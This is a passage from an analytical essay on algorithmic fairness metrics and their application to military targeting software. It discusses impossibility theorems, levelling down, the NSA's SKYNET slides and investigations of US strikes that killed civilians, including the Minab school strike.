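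p = p × x + (1 − p) × y, so y = p/(1 − p) × (1 − x)

If x and y are the same in both groups but p is not, the equation can hold for both only when x is 1 and y is 0, meaning the software predicts every case correctly. Kleinberg and colleagues show that a score can meet all three conditions only if prediction is perfect or the groups have equal base rates. They also show that a score can come close to meeting all three only if it is close to one of those cases. The theorem applies to human judges too, so replacing the software with people does not avoid it.

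Independence conflicts with the other families as well. *The Pokémon Theorem* (2026) cites a proof that every pair of the three is incompatible when base rates differ. For example, if a program satisfies separation by flagging the same share of reoffenders in both groups, and the same share of everyone else, it violates independence because it flags a larger share of the group with the higher reoffending rate, unless the flag carries no information.

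These theorems concern exact equality, which nobody expects in practice. Elzayn and Goldin (2026), in *An Accounting Identity for Algorithmic Fairness*, work out how much inequality has to remain. For any score that is calibrated over the population as a whole, they add up the gap in calibration between groups and the gaps in average score among people with the same outcome, each with a suitable weight. The sum always equals:

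mean squared error × [P(group 1 | has the property) − P(group 1 | lacks it)]

The total unfairness budget is a sum of a system's gaps on different fairness measures. An adjustment that leaves accuracy unchanged can only move unfairness from one measure to another, and one that lowers accuracy increases the total. Better prediction shrinks the total, so improving fairness need not reduce accuracy. However, gaps in opposite directions cancel in the sum, so a small total does not guarantee that each gap is small.

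Because the metrics conflict, developers can also report whichever one makes their system look fair. *It's complicated* (Meding, 2025), a study of the European Union's AI Act, calls this "fairness hacking."

### Is any metric a condition of fairness?

If fairness required both separation and sufficiency, nobody could treat two groups with different base rates fairly without perfect knowledge. If it also required independence, even perfect knowledge would not be enough, because a program that was always right would flag a larger share of the group with the higher base rate. Long argues that fairness does not require equal false positive rates, using essay marking as an example.

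A teacher has two classes of 30. In the first, 20 papers deserve an A and 10 deserve a B. In the second, 10 deserve an A and 20 deserve a B. Her Bs are correct 80 per cent of the time in both classes. She gives 10 Bs in the first class, 2 of them wrongly, and 20 in the second, 4 of them wrongly. The share of A papers that wrongly got a B is therefore 10 per cent (2 of 20) in the first class and 40 per cent (4 of 10) in the second. A student from the second class complains that he was four times as likely to get the wrong grade because of his class. Long replies that the student can fairly complain about the mistake, but not about how the teacher treated his class.

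Long argues that fairness depends mainly on the cut-off, which should reflect how bad each kind of error is. If correct decisions do no harm, the best cut-off is the harm of a false positive divided by the combined harm of a false positive and a false negative. A court that thinks a needless detention is nine times as bad as a mistaken release should detain only people whose risk is above 90 per cent. If each kind of error is equally bad for both groups, the cut-off should be the same for both.

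Calibration matters because without it, a single cut-off sets a different risk threshold for each group. Long imagines a score of 8 that means an 80 per cent risk for white defendants but only 60 per cent for black defendants. A judge who detains everyone with an 8 is then wrong about 20 per cent of the white defendants with that score and 40 per cent of the black defendants. Long allows different cut-offs if detention harms one group more, but the justification is then the difference in harm, not base rates.

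In *On Statistical Criteria of Algorithmic Fairness*, Hedden (2021) reaches a similar conclusion with a thought experiment. Everyone receives a coin labelled with its true chance of landing heads and goes into one of two rooms. A program reads each label and predicts heads if the chance is above one half. In room A, 12 people have coins labelled 0.75 and 8 have coins labelled 0.125. In room B, 10 have coins labelled 0.6 and 10 have coins labelled 0.4. If the coins land exactly as often as their labels suggest, each room gets 10 heads from 20 people, so the base rates are equal.

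The program ignores the rooms and uses the best possible evidence, so it is hard to see how it could be unfair to anyone because of their room. Yet its false positive rate is 30 per cent in room A and 40 per cent in room B, its false negative rate is 10 per cent in A and 40 per cent in B, and its precision is 75 per cent in A and 60 per cent in B. Of the eleven criteria that Hedden tests, the program meets only calibration within groups. It violates the others because the coins in room B are closer to 50:50 and so harder to predict.

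Many critics object that real groups are not like rooms. A room has no effect on the coins in it, whereas race can affect where people live, how closely the police watch them and what their records contain. Hedden concedes this, but replies that one counterexample is enough to refute the claim that a metric is always necessary for fairness. He is right, though that is a strong claim. In a summary of their paper for the Montreal AI Ethics Institute, some critics accept that the metrics are not necessary for every system, but argue that they may still be necessary for some of the most widely used ones.

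Unequal error rates can also cause harm even if the software is not at fault. Chouldechova analyses a policy in which a high-risk score brings a longer sentence. If that sentence were one year longer, then at the false positive rates in ProPublica's data, among defendants who would not reoffend, black defendants would serve on average about two and a half months more than white defendants.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Algorithmic Fairness* (2025), a survey by the legal scholar Deborah Hellman, reports Lily Hu's argument that a score calibrated for black and white people, or for men and women, will not be calibrated for every group those people belong to unless it predicts perfectly. If so, the claim that a calibrated score "means the same thing" for everyone is too strong.

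A more practical weakness of calibration is that researchers can only check it against recorded outcomes. For COMPAS those were arrests, which, as Long also points out, are not the same as crimes. If the police arrest innocent people from one group more often, a score can match the arrest records perfectly and still overstate that group's risk of committing crimes.

Hellman's survey also describes a position between the two camps. Boris Babic and Zoë Johnson King (2025) look at the ratio of false positives to false negatives, because it may reveal that someone cares less about one group. In ProPublica's data, this ratio was about 1.5 for black defendants and 0.8 for white ones. Hellman treats such a difference as a reason for suspicion but not as proof, since the ratio also depends on the base rate. Hedden likewise accepts that a gap on any of the rejected metrics may be some evidence of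 unfairness. The papers therefore agree more than their titles suggest, since both treat a gap in error rates as worth investigating but not as settling whether the system is unfair.

Narayanan (2025), in *What If Algorithmic Fairness Is a Category Error?*, thinks the debate is too narrow, because even if ProPublica had found no racial gap, it would still be doubtful whether a state may lock people up for crimes it expects them to commit. Narayanan, who co-wrote a standard textbook on fairness metrics, regards them as diagnostic tools and never as constraints to satisfy.

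The objection to detention in that case is what Hellman's survey calls a non-comparative complaint, one about what the state owes each person regardless of how it treats others. The fairness metrics in all three families address comparative complaints, but the duty of distinction is non-comparative.

### From courtrooms to targets

Independence would mean that a targeting system marks the same share of every group as lawful targets. Separation would mean that civilians in every group run the same risk of being wrongly marked as targets, and that fighters in every group have the same chance of being detected. Sufficiency would mean that a recommendation is equally likely to be right for people in every group.

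Independence, which requires a system to mark people from each community at the same rate, is the fairness metric least suited to targeting. It makes sense when an institution distributes benefits, such as jobs or university places, but air strikes are not a benefit that groups can claim a fair share of. If most of the fighters come from one community, equal rates would require the system to overlook some of them or to mark civilians elsewhere.

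Separation is more appealing in war, because a wrongful mark can kill, but it is very hard to measure there. The people whom COMPAS scored had names and criminal records, and ProPublica could count them all. People enter a targeting system's data by walking past a camera or using a phone on a monitored network, and the army may not know which group they belong to. There may also be no count of the civilians whom the system assessed and left unmarked. Without that count, nobody can calculate the false positive rate, because its denominator is all the civilians assessed.

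Precision is easier to measure, since it requires checking only the people the system marked. ProPublica could wait two years and look up who had been arrested, but an army may never learn whether a person it killed was labelled correctly, and its casualty records may simply repeat the label that led to the strike. Checking calibration against those records would then show only that the system agrees with the army's earlier judgements.

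The base rate is also unknown, and it changes as fighters withdraw, civilians flee or return, and the front moves. If the share of fighters falls in one group's district but not in another's, a score that meant the same thing for both groups in March may not in April, even if the software is unchanged. Error rates may be more stable than precision because they do not depend directly on the base rate. But they stay the same only as long as fighters and civilians produce the same sensor data as before, and fighters who know they are being watched have good reason to change how they dress, travel and use their phones.

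## Can a targeting system pass one test and fail the other?

Real wars lack civilian counts, so this section uses an invented example in which everyone's true status is specified from the start. The figures for groups A and B below do not describe any real system.

Suppose an army observes two groups of 10,000 people, which could be two ethnic communities or the residents of two districts. Group A includes 1,000 fighters and group B includes 100. Every fighter is a lawful target and no civilian is taking part in the hostilities, which leaves out disputed cases like the rebel cook. Software marks some of these people as lawful targets.

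The test for distinction measures how many civilians the software marks and how far an officer can trust a mark, and the test for group bias checks whether those figures differ between groups A and B.

| Version of the software | Fighters marked (A / B) | Civilians marked (A / B) | False positive rate (A / B) | Precision (A / B) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equal error rates | 900 / 90 | 90 / 99 | 1% / 1% | 91% / 48% |
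| Equal precision | 900 / 90 | 90 / 9 | 1% / 0.09% | 91% / 91% |
| No civilians marked | 900 / 40 | 0 / 0 | 0% / 0% | 100% / 100% |
| Before levelling down | 900 / 90 | 90 / 198 | 1% / 2% | 91% / 31% |
| After levelling down | 900 / 90 | 180 / 198 | 2% / 2% | 83% / 31% |

### Equal error rates

In the first version, the software finds 90 per cent of the fighters and wrongly marks 1 per cent of the civilians in each group. This satisfies separation, so a civilian in B runs the same risk of being wrongly marked as a civilian in A, and an auditor who compared error rates would find no group bias.

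The marks are still much less reliable in B. Of the 990 people the software marks in A, 900 are fighters. Of the 189 it marks in B, 90 are fighters and 99 are civilians, so more than half of its marks there are wrong. This is because B has 99 civilians for every fighter, so marking 1 per cent of the civilians picks out more people than marking 90 per cent of the fighters.

An officer who learned to trust the software in A, where it was right ten times out of eleven, could move to B and approve strikes on 99 civilians even though the software had not changed. Whether those strikes were unlawful would depend on what she knew and checked. If she could have found out that hardly anyone in B was a fighter, it is hard to see how a belief based on the mark alone could be reasonable. The better figure for A doesn't excuse unchecked strikes there either, since 90 of the people marked are civilians.

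### Equal precision

Now suppose the army flies drones with better cameras over B. The software finds the same 90 fighters but wrongly marks only 9 civilians. Precision is 91 per cent in both groups, so an officer can trust a mark equally in either one.

Civilians in A are now 11 times as likely as civilians in B to be wrongly marked (1 per cent against 0.09 per cent). When precision and detection rates are the same in both, the difference in base rates makes a gap of that size unavoidable. This follows from the same identity that explained the COMPAS figures.

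Nobody in A is worse off, and 90 fewer civilians in B are on the target list. But the false positive rates for A and B, which were equal, now differ by a factor of eleven. An army that chose between the two versions only by the gap in these rates, the measure ProPublica relied on, would pick the one that wrongly marks 189 civilians over the one that wrongly marks 99.

Civilians in A may still object that the army did not fly the better cameras over them too. The duty to do everything feasible to verify a target covers this complaint without any comparison of error rates, but the comparison is evidence of what is feasible. If the army can reduce the risk to civilians to 0.09 per cent in B, it has to explain why it could not do so in A, where the same rate would mean about 8 wrongly marked civilians instead of 90. There may be a good explanation, such as a shortage of drones or thicker cloud.

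### A large gap and no civilians marked

In the third version the software marks no civilians, but it finds 90 per cent of the fighters in A and 40 per cent in B. An auditor would rightly call this a large disparity. The developers might have trained the software mostly on pictures of A's fighters, whose equipment looks different from B's.

The disparity does not seem to wrong any civilian. Fighters in A were lawful targets, so they cannot object that the army overlooked other fighters in B. The attacking army's own soldiers have the best reason to complain, because they face 60 undetected fighters in B.

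Civilians could still die without appearing in the table, because it counts only the people the software marks. If the army strikes 900 fighters in A and 40 in B, more unmarked civilians will probably be near a strike in A than in B.

The obvious way to remove the disparity could be worse than leaving it. An engineer could lower the software's cut-off in B until it found 90 per cent of the fighters there too. If B then had the figures in the first row of the table, the army would have found 50 more fighters and put 99 civilians on the target list.

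### Levelling down

Suppose instead that the software wrongly marks 1 per cent of civilians in A and 2 per cent in B. An auditor reports that civilians in B run twice the risk, and the army orders its engineers to remove the gap. They could improve the software's performance in B, or make it worse in A until it wrongly marks 2 per cent of civilians there too. The second option would add 90 civilians in A to the target list without removing any in B.

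Mittelstadt, Wachter and Russell (2023) call this "levelling down" in *The Unfairness of Fair Machine Learning*. They define it as achieving fairness by making every group worse off, or by bringing the better-off groups down to the level of the worst-off. They give the example of a cancer screening program that misses more cancers in one group than in another. A developer can equalise the rates by making the program miss more cancers in the better-served group.

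Mathematically, a program can close the gap between two groups by performing worse for the group it handles better, though no sensible engineer would set out to do this. *Open Challenges on Fairness of Artificial Intelligence in Medical Imaging Applications* (2024) notes that replacing some of the program's predictions for that group with a coin toss would reduce the gap. Researchers have found this effect, called levelling down, in many popular fairness methods for both images and text. In the invented example, an engineer could close the gap by randomly marking as targets one in every 99 people in A whom the software had left alone, which would add about 90 civilians and one fighter to the target list.

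In the extreme case, software that marked all 20,000 people would satisfy independence and separation, because it would select both groups at the same rate and have the same error rates in both, but it would not distinguish fighters from civilians.

Mittelstadt and colleagues propose "levelling up" instead. They would require every group to have at least "a minimal selection rate, precision, or recall" (recall is the true positive rate). For targeting, the natural version is a minimum precision and a maximum false positive rate in each group. If the minimum precision were 90 per cent, A would pass before the levelling down and B would fail, with 31 per cent. Raising A's error rate would not help B, and A would then fail too, because its precision would fall to 83 per cent. Mittelstadt and colleagues would still measure gaps between groups, but to find problems.

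In war, somebody could read a minimum of 90 per cent precision as permission to be wrong about one person in ten, but the law contains no such allowance. The minimum makes more sense as a condition for using the software at all, and each mark would still need verification.

### Replies to the levelling-down objection

One reply to the objection is that comparisons between groups are still worth making, because a gap can matter because of how it came about. If the developers collected little data on B because they cared less about the people there, they wronged civilians in B. That is a good reason to investigate a gap, but not to level down, since making things equally bad in A would not undo the wrong.

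Hertweck, Heitz and Loi (2024), in *What's Distributive Justice Got to Do with It?*, argue that critics have misunderstood the purpose of group metrics. A theory of justice sets out what each individual should receive. Real systems never deliver this perfectly, and group metrics are meant to test whether the departures from the ideal fall more heavily on some groups. The ideal need not be equality. In an example they borrow from the philosopher Harry Frankfurt, ten people each need five units of food to live, but there are only 40 units. With equal shares of four, everyone would die, while unequal shares could save eight.

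Their account fits targeting well. The ideal is that no attacker directs an attack at a civilian, and it applies to each person separately. If a system met this ideal perfectly, Hertweck and colleagues would see no need to test how its failures fall on different groups, because it would have no failures. The detection gap in the software that marks no civilians is therefore no injustice to civilians. When a system falls short, they would check both how close it comes to the ideal and whether its failures are concentrated in one group. An army that checked only the second could be satisfied with the levelled-down software.

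They concede that enforcing equal departures from an ideal can still level down, even when that ideal isn't equality, and they suggest combining group comparisons with the minimums that Mittelstadt and colleagues propose. The two sides therefore largely agree on targeting. The gap between 1 and 2 per cent is a reason to find out what is going wrong in B, but it doesn't justify harming anybody in A.

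*On the Societal Impact of Machine Learning* (2025) repeats a criticism that the standard metrics treat a positive classification as equally valuable to everyone. That is another, simpler reason they suit war badly, since the danger of being marked varies a good deal from person to person. An analyst may have a week to check a mark on a man who sleeps in the same house every night, but only minutes to check one on a man in a moving car, so two groups could have the same false positive rate and very different numbers of deaths.

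### From marks to attacks

None of the versions in the table shows that anyone broke the law, because people are supposed to check each mark before an attack. Their checks can change every figure.

Suppose analysts review all 1,179 marks made by the software with equal error rates. They remove nine in ten of the wrongly marked civilians, but they also mistakenly remove one in ten of the fighters. The list would then contain 810 fighters and 9 civilians in A, and 81 fighters and about 10 civilians in B. Precision would rise from 91 to 99 per cent in A and from 48 to 89 per cent in B. The number of wrongly marked civilians on the list would fall from 189 to about 19, without any change to the software.

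Checking can also create a bias that the software does not have. Analysts in A see that the marks are nearly always right, which encourages automation bias. Suppose they become careless and remove only two in ten of the wrongly marked civilians there, while analysts in B, who are used to seeing bad marks, still remove nine in ten. The list would then contain 72 civilians from A and about 10 from B. The software's error rates are equal in A and B, but civilians in A would be eight times as likely to remain on the list because the marks there are more often right.

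### Can a group's base rate settle doubt about one person?

The software with equal error rates may mark two people, one from each group, who did exactly the same things in front of the same cameras. An officer should then be 91 per cent confident that the person from A is a fighter, but only 48 per cent confident about the person from B. The difference arises only because a larger share of the other people in A are fighters.

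Before any mark, the odds that a person is a fighter are 1 to 9 in A and 1 to 99 in B. The software marks 90 per cent of fighters and 1 per cent of civilians, so a mark multiplies the odds by 90 in either group, to 10 to 1 in A and 10 to 11 in B. The factor of 90 comes from data about the person, and the starting odds come from the group.

An officer who ignored the groups and pooled all the marks would find that 990 out of 1,179 were right, or 84 per cent, and would be dangerously overconfident about everyone marked in B. *Algorithmic and Non-Algorithmic Fairness*, an article that compares algorithms with ordinary discrimination in hiring, tentatively allows that a fair system may sometimes violate calibration when base rates differ. In targeting, that seems tolerable only when the score errs on the side of caution. Using 84 per cent for everyone would make the army somewhat underconfident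 about marked people in A, where the figure should be 91, but it could get a civilian killed in B, where it should be 48.

A low base rate is therefore a legitimate reason for more doubt. It is less clear that a high one can remove doubt. Suppose an army knows that 95 of the 100 men in a village are fighters. An officer sees one of them walking along a road and knows nothing else about him. If only the probability mattered, she would have better grounds for attacking him than for attacking a marked man in A. She would also have the same grounds for attacking each of the others, even knowing that five of the 100 were civilians.

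The law does not allow this, because she has verified nothing about this man. Article 50 of Additional Protocol I also provides that a civilian population remains civilian even when there are fighters among it.

Even if commanders never exaggerated such percentages, the rule would still be justified, because evidence about a person should depend on whether that person is a fighter or a civilian. If the marked man in A were a civilian, the software would probably not have marked him. If the man on the road were a civilian, the share of fighters in his village would be almost the same. If he is judged by the 95 per cent figure, he therefore cannot show by his conduct that he is harmless.

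The strongest objection is that soldiers use base rates constantly and could not fight without them. Nobody expects a patrol to ignore that a man is in a front-line trench. But his presence there is a fact about him, and civilians have almost no innocent reason to be in a trench. By contrast, he was born into his ethnic group and may be unable to leave his village. The distinction is less clear in a camp or convoy, where some people have joined a fighting force and others are relatives or drivers.

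Background knowledge can properly guide where an officer looks and how quickly she acts, and it will inevitably affect how she interprets ambiguous behaviour. If she requires 90 per cent confidence, a mark alone is enough in A but not in B, so the base rate has in effect decided the matter for the person in A. Under a more cautious rule, a low base rate could add checks but a high one could not remove them, so every finding would rest on something the army had learned about the person. This rule would slow the army down and make it miss some lawful targets, as the presumption of civilian status does.

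### SKYNET

Armies rarely publish error rates for the systems they use to find people. One of the few public examples is a set of slides that the US National Security Agency (NSA) wrote in June 2012 about a program it called SKYNET. Edward Snowden leaked the slides, and The Intercept published them as *SKYNET* (2015).

SKYNET looked for couriers working for al-Qaeda's senior leaders. It searched about 55 million phones seen in Pakistan for any that behaved like a courier's. It used 80 features drawn from records of when, where and how people used their phones, such as how often a phone travelled and how many calls it received a day. The software did not look at whether a phone had contacted a known suspect.

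The agency had the phones of only seven known couriers to learn from. Its analysts left out each of the seven in turn, trained the software on the other six and 100,000 random phones, and checked whether it could find the one they had left out. They assumed that none of the random phones belonged to a target. They then set the cut-off so that the software missed half of the couriers, and counted how many of the other phones it flagged.

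The first method compared each phone with an average courier. It flagged 20 per cent of the ordinary phones, or 43 per cent when it used only outgoing activity. A random forest, which combines the results of many decision trees, reduced the false alarm rate to 0.18 per cent. The analysts then added phone numbers from intelligence reports containing the word "courier", keeping those with "interesting" travel patterns, and the rate fell to 0.008 per cent. That step risks circularity, because they chose the new examples partly for the behaviour the software was learning to detect.

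Nextgov's *Did NSA's Terrorist-Hunting SKYNET Computer Target Innocents?* (2016) repeated calculations from a critical report in Ars Technica, a technology news site. A false-alarm rate of 0.18 per cent across 55 million phones would wrongly flag about 99,000 people. Even a rate of 0.008 per cent would wrongly flag 4,400. The software missed half the couriers at that setting, so most flagged people would be couriers only if Pakistan had more than 8,800 of them. Al-Qaeda's leaders are very unlikely to have had that many.

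This is the problem of group B on a much larger scale, but the calculation assumes that the agency acted on every phone above the cut-off. The slides describe a closer look at only the highest-scoring phones. Among the top 500, 21 were already "tasked", meaning that the agency was collecting intelligence on them, while a random 500 would have included fewer than one. The analysts took this as a sign that they were on the right track. It does show that the software did better than chance, but agreement with the agency's existing suspicions is weaker evidence than a confirmed identity. The other 479 people may have been couriers or just people who travelled like them.

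Patrick Ball, a data scientist at the Human Rights Data Analysis Group, told Ars Technica that the agency's assessment was worthless if it had trained and tested the software on the same records. The slides show that analysts left each of the seven couriers out of the training data when testing the software on that courier. It is unclear whether they also measured false alarms on phones left out of training. Ball was milder in SC Magazine's *Is an NSA algorithm really killing thousands of innocent people?*, calling the random forest a good algorithm but the training data insufficient and unrepresentative, and the validation inadequate. With seven couriers, a single phone changes the miss rate by 14 percentage points, so the headline figures are very uncertain and could be too high or too low.

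According to the slides, the highest-scoring phone that had travelled to Peshawar and Lahore probably belonged to Ahmad Zaidan, Al Jazeera's bureau chief in Islamabad. They list him as a member of al-Qaeda and the Muslim Brotherhood, and as an Al Jazeera employee. Zaidan, who had interviewed Osama bin Laden, denies any association with al-Qaeda. His job required him to travel to conflict areas and talk to people connected with militants, which would make his phone records look much like a courier's.

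If the label was wrong, comparing error rates by ethnicity or religion might never have revealed the problem, because it was Zaidan's occupation that set him apart. The slides contain no such comparison. Even a correct label would not have settled his legal status, because under the ICRC's guidance a courier is not automatically a lawful target.

Nobody has publicly shown that SKYNET led to a strike. Ars Technica suggested that the agency could use it to choose drone targets, while Nextgov found its purpose unclear. Jim Treinen, a security executive quoted by SC Magazine, thought it more likely that the software advised human analysts who made the final decisions, "or at least I would hope so".

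Zaidan sued the US government, arguing that SKYNET had put him on a list of people it intended to kill. In 2018 a federal judge in Washington assumed that his name was on the SKYNET list, but found it speculative that he was therefore on a kill list. Zaidan had not identified anyone on the SKYNET list whom the United States had attacked. The judge allowed his co-plaintiff, Bilal Abdul Kareem, to continue because Kareem relied on five bombings he had narrowly survived in Syria, not on SKYNET. An appeals court dismissed Kareem's case too in January 2021 (Klehm, 2021, *D.C. Circuit Dismisses "Kill List" Case for Lack of Standing*). Both men lost because they had not shown enough to bring a case, so neither ruling decided how the government chose its targets.

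## What went wrong in known strikes on civilians?

After some strikes that kill civilians, military investigators examine how the attackers chose the target, but they often publish only a summary. Investigators and reporters have uncovered enough about four American strikes to ask the same five questions about each: what the attackers believed, what was true, where the error arose, what role software played, and whether comparing error rates between groups would have caught the error.

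### The school in Minab

On 28 February 2026, the first day of the American and Israeli war on Iran, missiles hit the Shajareh Tayyebeh elementary school in Minab, in southern Iran, as parents were hurrying there to take their children home. Iranian state media have given several death tolls. One, reported by Al-Monitor (2026), lists 155 dead: 73 boys, 47 girls, 26 teachers, seven parents, a bus driver and one other adult. Others run to 175 or more. In a letter that Senator Schiff's office (2026) published in July, 25 senators wrote that the higher toll, if true, would make this the US military's largest civilian casualty incident since 1991.

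The school building had once belonged to a naval base of the Islamic Revolutionary Guard Corps (IRGC), a branch of Iran's armed forces. People briefed on the preliminary inquiry told The New York Times (2026) that officers at Central Command had drawn up the target coordinates from outdated Defense Intelligence Agency (DIA) data, which labelled the building itself as a military target. Accounts differ on what planners thought it was. One person quoted in The Washington Post's *Iranian school was on U.S. target list* (2026) said planners had identified it as a factory. Another knew of an arms depot in the same area but could not say whether planners had confused the two.

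Satellite images made it fairly plain that the building had become a school. Between 2013 and 2016 a fence went up between it and the base. The nearby watchtowers disappeared, three public entrances opened, and someone painted a sports field on the asphalt and painted the walls blue and pink. The school also had a public website with photographs of its pupils, according to *America's AI War Has No Civilian Stop Rule* (2026), an opinion article in Foreign Policy in Focus.

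Admiral Brad Cooper, who heads Central Command, told a House committee in May that the school stood on "an active IRGC cruise missile base". Even if he is right, the base was a lawful target, but the school was one only if somebody was using the school itself for military action. His point would matter more if the officers had aimed at the base and foreseen harm to the school, because the legal question would then be proportionality. The Times's sources instead describe a mistake about the school building.

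Airwars, a British group that tracks civilian deaths from air strikes, noted in *As the Pentagon stays quiet, AP reconstructs a US strike* that five months after the strike the Pentagon had neither accepted responsibility nor released its findings. There is little doubt about the American role, because no other party to the war uses Tomahawk missiles and a verified video shows one hitting the base beside the school. According to the Washington Examiner's *Iran school allegedly hit by US was on active missile site* (2026), Cooper told the House committee that he and his staff had reviewed 39 reported strikes on schools and health facilities, and that this was the only one that "correlated with a U.S. strike".

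### An entry that nobody corrected

According to press reports about the unreleased investigation, an intelligence analyst noted in 2019 that the naval site in Minab seemed to have turned into a school. The analyst entered the remark in a digital tool that was not connected to the database planners use to develop targets. Others reviewed the site several more times in the following years, but nobody updated the database. The 25 senators repeated this press account with the caveat "if accurate". In a separate letter, Senator Kaine (2026) asked Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth why the school had stayed on the target list for years after the analyst's warning.

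The Decoder's *The US military used AI to pick thousands of targets*, which summarises a Los Angeles Times investigation, describes the database, called MIDB. It dates from the 1980s and still depends heavily on manual data entry. Its automated replacement is years behind schedule. At least two other intelligence databases have never been linked to it.

Old imagery doesn't fully explain the mistake, though people often blame it and the images were reportedly seven years old. An image from 2019 would already have shown the fence, the entrances and the play area, which is presumably what the analyst noticed. The label was therefore further out of date than the image, and newer images would not have helped unless somebody had checked the label against them.

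Two safeguards could still have stopped the strike. The Pentagon's target-development software displayed alerts that intelligence needed rechecking. Three sources told CNN that officials had ignored these alerts for "expediency", according to The New Arab's *US ignored intelligence warnings before deadly Minab school strike* (2026). If that is true, it will be hard to argue that officials reasonably believed the building was military. Commanders can also order target vetting, an optional check on the accuracy of the underlying intelligence, but it is unclear whether anyone ordered it here. One former senior intelligence official told the Los Angeles Times that skipping it on the first day of a campaign would be unthinkable.

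Outsiders cannot yet check most of this. The investigating team submitted its findings to Central Command in April. In July, CNN's *US military hasn’t conducted standard review of intelligence* (2026) reported that commanders had never ordered the third stage of the usual damage assessment, in which analysts review all relevant imagery and other intelligence. A US official replied that the independent investigation replaced that stage, and blamed the delay on failures that went back years and involved many layers of the system.

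In 1999 the CIA, using old maps, mistook the Chinese embassy in Belgrade for the headquarters of a Yugoslav arms agency. The air strike on the embassy killed three Chinese citizens. Military planners had assumed that the CIA had verified the site. George Tenet, then the agency's director, told Congress that database maintenance had suffered because the workforce was "spread thin".

### Staff cuts and AI at Minab

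Critics have linked the Minab strike to staff cuts. The law professor Rebecca Crootof writes in *Blame the Pentagon, Not AI, for Preventable Targeting Mistakes* (2026) that the Pentagon hired about 166 people from 2022 to reduce civilian harm, that it eliminated those positions under Hegseth, and that the schoolgirls suffered the consequences. At a Senate hearing in April, Senator Kirsten Gillibrand asked Hegseth why he had cut the division by 90 per cent. He replied that the Pentagon has an "ironclad commitment" to preventing civilian deaths and "every resource necessary", according to the Philadelphia Inquirer (2026).

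The cuts are well documented, but their effect on this strike is not. They cannot explain how the wrong entry got into the database or why nobody acted on the note from 2019. The entry also stayed in the database through the years when the new staff were in place. The cuts may have removed people who would have caught it in early 2026. The investigation might settle that, if it is ever published.

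A longer decline in the targeting profession is probably a better explanation. Jack Shanahan, a retired general who once ran Project Maven, the Pentagon's programme for using AI to analyse drone footage and other intelligence, told the Los Angeles Times that targeting had declined as a career over two decades of counterterrorism, and that by 2017 he could barely find people to do it. The DIA had also historically paid more attention to Iran's missiles, and to China and North Korea, than to Iran's navy, according to the Times.

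Suspicion first fell on AI because Maven's software suggested, located and ranked targets throughout the campaign, including about 1,000 on the first day. In a letter quoted by Common Dreams, House Democrats asked Hegseth whether AI had identified the school and, if so, whether a person had checked. The Pentagon has not publicly answered. Speaking generally, Cooper said that "humans will always make final decisions on what to shoot".

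Officials told The New York Times that investigators had considered AI and that new technology was unlikely to have caused the error. *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike* (Albergotti, 2026) reached the same conclusion from interviews with former officers. The compound was a deliberate target, one that planners choose in advance, and had probably been on a list that Central Command had kept for decades. Albergotti adds, plausibly, that AI would have been unlikely to make this mistake because an internet search would have turned up the school. But in the system he describes, human reviewers would normally have had to notice something odd before they asked computer-vision software to compare old and new images, and without the older images they had no reason to ask.

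The officials who say the software was not to blame are anonymous and work for the government that bought it. Still, the error they describe, a wrong entry in an old database, is enough to cause the strike without AI. They haven't ruled out that AI made the error more dangerous. Software that turns a database into a ranked list of coordinates in seconds also removes the hours in which somebody might have looked at a photograph. Oliverio (2026), in *AI military targeting may move faster than humans can authenticate, critics warn*, reports that witnesses at a congressional hearing in September said human approval may not be enough to keep control of decisions made with AI.

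If the DIA had checked a sample of its database entries against recent images, and the sample had included Minab, the check would have revealed the school before anyone compared error rates by the religion or ethnicity of the people living nearby. Sorting the entries by age would have been more useful than comparing groups, since old entries are the most likely to be wrong.

A comparison by country or type of site might have found a real disparity between groups of civilians. If the agency neglected Iranian naval sites, people living beside them ran a higher risk than people near sites it watched closely. That disparity would have come from the agency's priorities, not from anything a model had learned, and the remedy would have been to check the entries.

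### Kabul and Kunduz

On 29 August 2021, during the American withdrawal from Afghanistan, a US drone fired a missile at a white Toyota in a courtyard in Kabul. Three days earlier a suicide bomber had killed 13 American service members at the airport, and analysts had intelligence that the Islamic State's Afghan branch would use a car like this one in another attack. They followed the driver for about eight hours and thought the containers he loaded held explosives. The driver, Zemari Ahmadi, worked for an American aid organisation, and his family and employer said the containers held water. The strike killed ten civilians, seven of them children.

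The Air Force's inspector general, Lieutenant General Sami Said, reviewed the strike that autumn. He blamed errors of execution, confirmation bias (the habit of reading new evidence as support for existing beliefs) and poor communication. He found no violation of the law of war, and the Pentagon punished nobody. Ahmadi's employer called the review inadequate. Crootof argues more broadly that officials repeatedly describe preventable strikes as tragic accidents, and that neither international nor American law gives the victims a remedy when nobody acted wilfully.

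No software chose the target in Kabul, as far as the published findings show. People watched video and misread it much as a classifier might, by relying on proxies that fitted many innocent people. White Toyotas are common in Kabul, and so are men who load containers into them. Comparing error rates between groups would not have helped much, because the features that made Ahmadi look suspicious weren't particular to any group of residents.

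The Kunduz strike began with a technical fault. On 3 October 2015 an American gunship attacked a hospital run by the medical charity Médecins Sans Frontières (MSF), killing at least 42 people. The crew meant to hit a different building, which the Taliban had seized. According to the summary Central Command published the following April, the crew entered the right coordinates, but the aircraft had moved away from its planned position after a missile threat, and its targeting system pointed them to an open field. They looked for a building that matched the description they had heard over the radio and chose the hospital. When the aircraft later returned to its planned orbit, the system pointed to the correct building, but the crew kept targeting the hospital.

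The hospital was on a list of protected sites, but the crew had taken off in a hurry without the list. Military investigators concluded that some personnel had broken the rules of engagement and the law of armed conflict. The military disciplined sixteen people but brought no criminal charges, because Central Command held that an unintentional attack was not a war crime. MSF rejected the idea that the military could investigate itself and kept asking for an independent inquiry.

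Crootof attributes both Afghan strikes to confirmation bias and contrasts them with an older case of automation bias. In 1988 the warship USS Vincennes shot down an Iranian airliner, killing 290 people, after its combat system marked the plane with the symbol for a fighter jet. The crew trusted the symbol although other data contradicted it. In Kunduz the crew made the opposite mistake and trusted their own eyes after the machine had corrected itself. Telling operators to rely less on the machine would therefore have been good advice on the Vincennes but would have reinforced the Kunduz crew's mistake.

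In Kunduz, the targeting system was wrong about a position on the ground, and it would have been off by the same distance whoever was inside the buildings. Comparing error rates by group would therefore not help explain the error.

### The van in Barisha

On the night of 26 October 2019, American special forces raided the compound of Abu Bakr al-Baghdadi, the leader of the Islamic State, near the Syrian village of Barisha. About 300 metres away, a man named Barakat was getting a lift home with two friends from the olive press where they worked as labourers. Helicopters fired on their vehicle. Both friends died, and Barakat lost his right arm.

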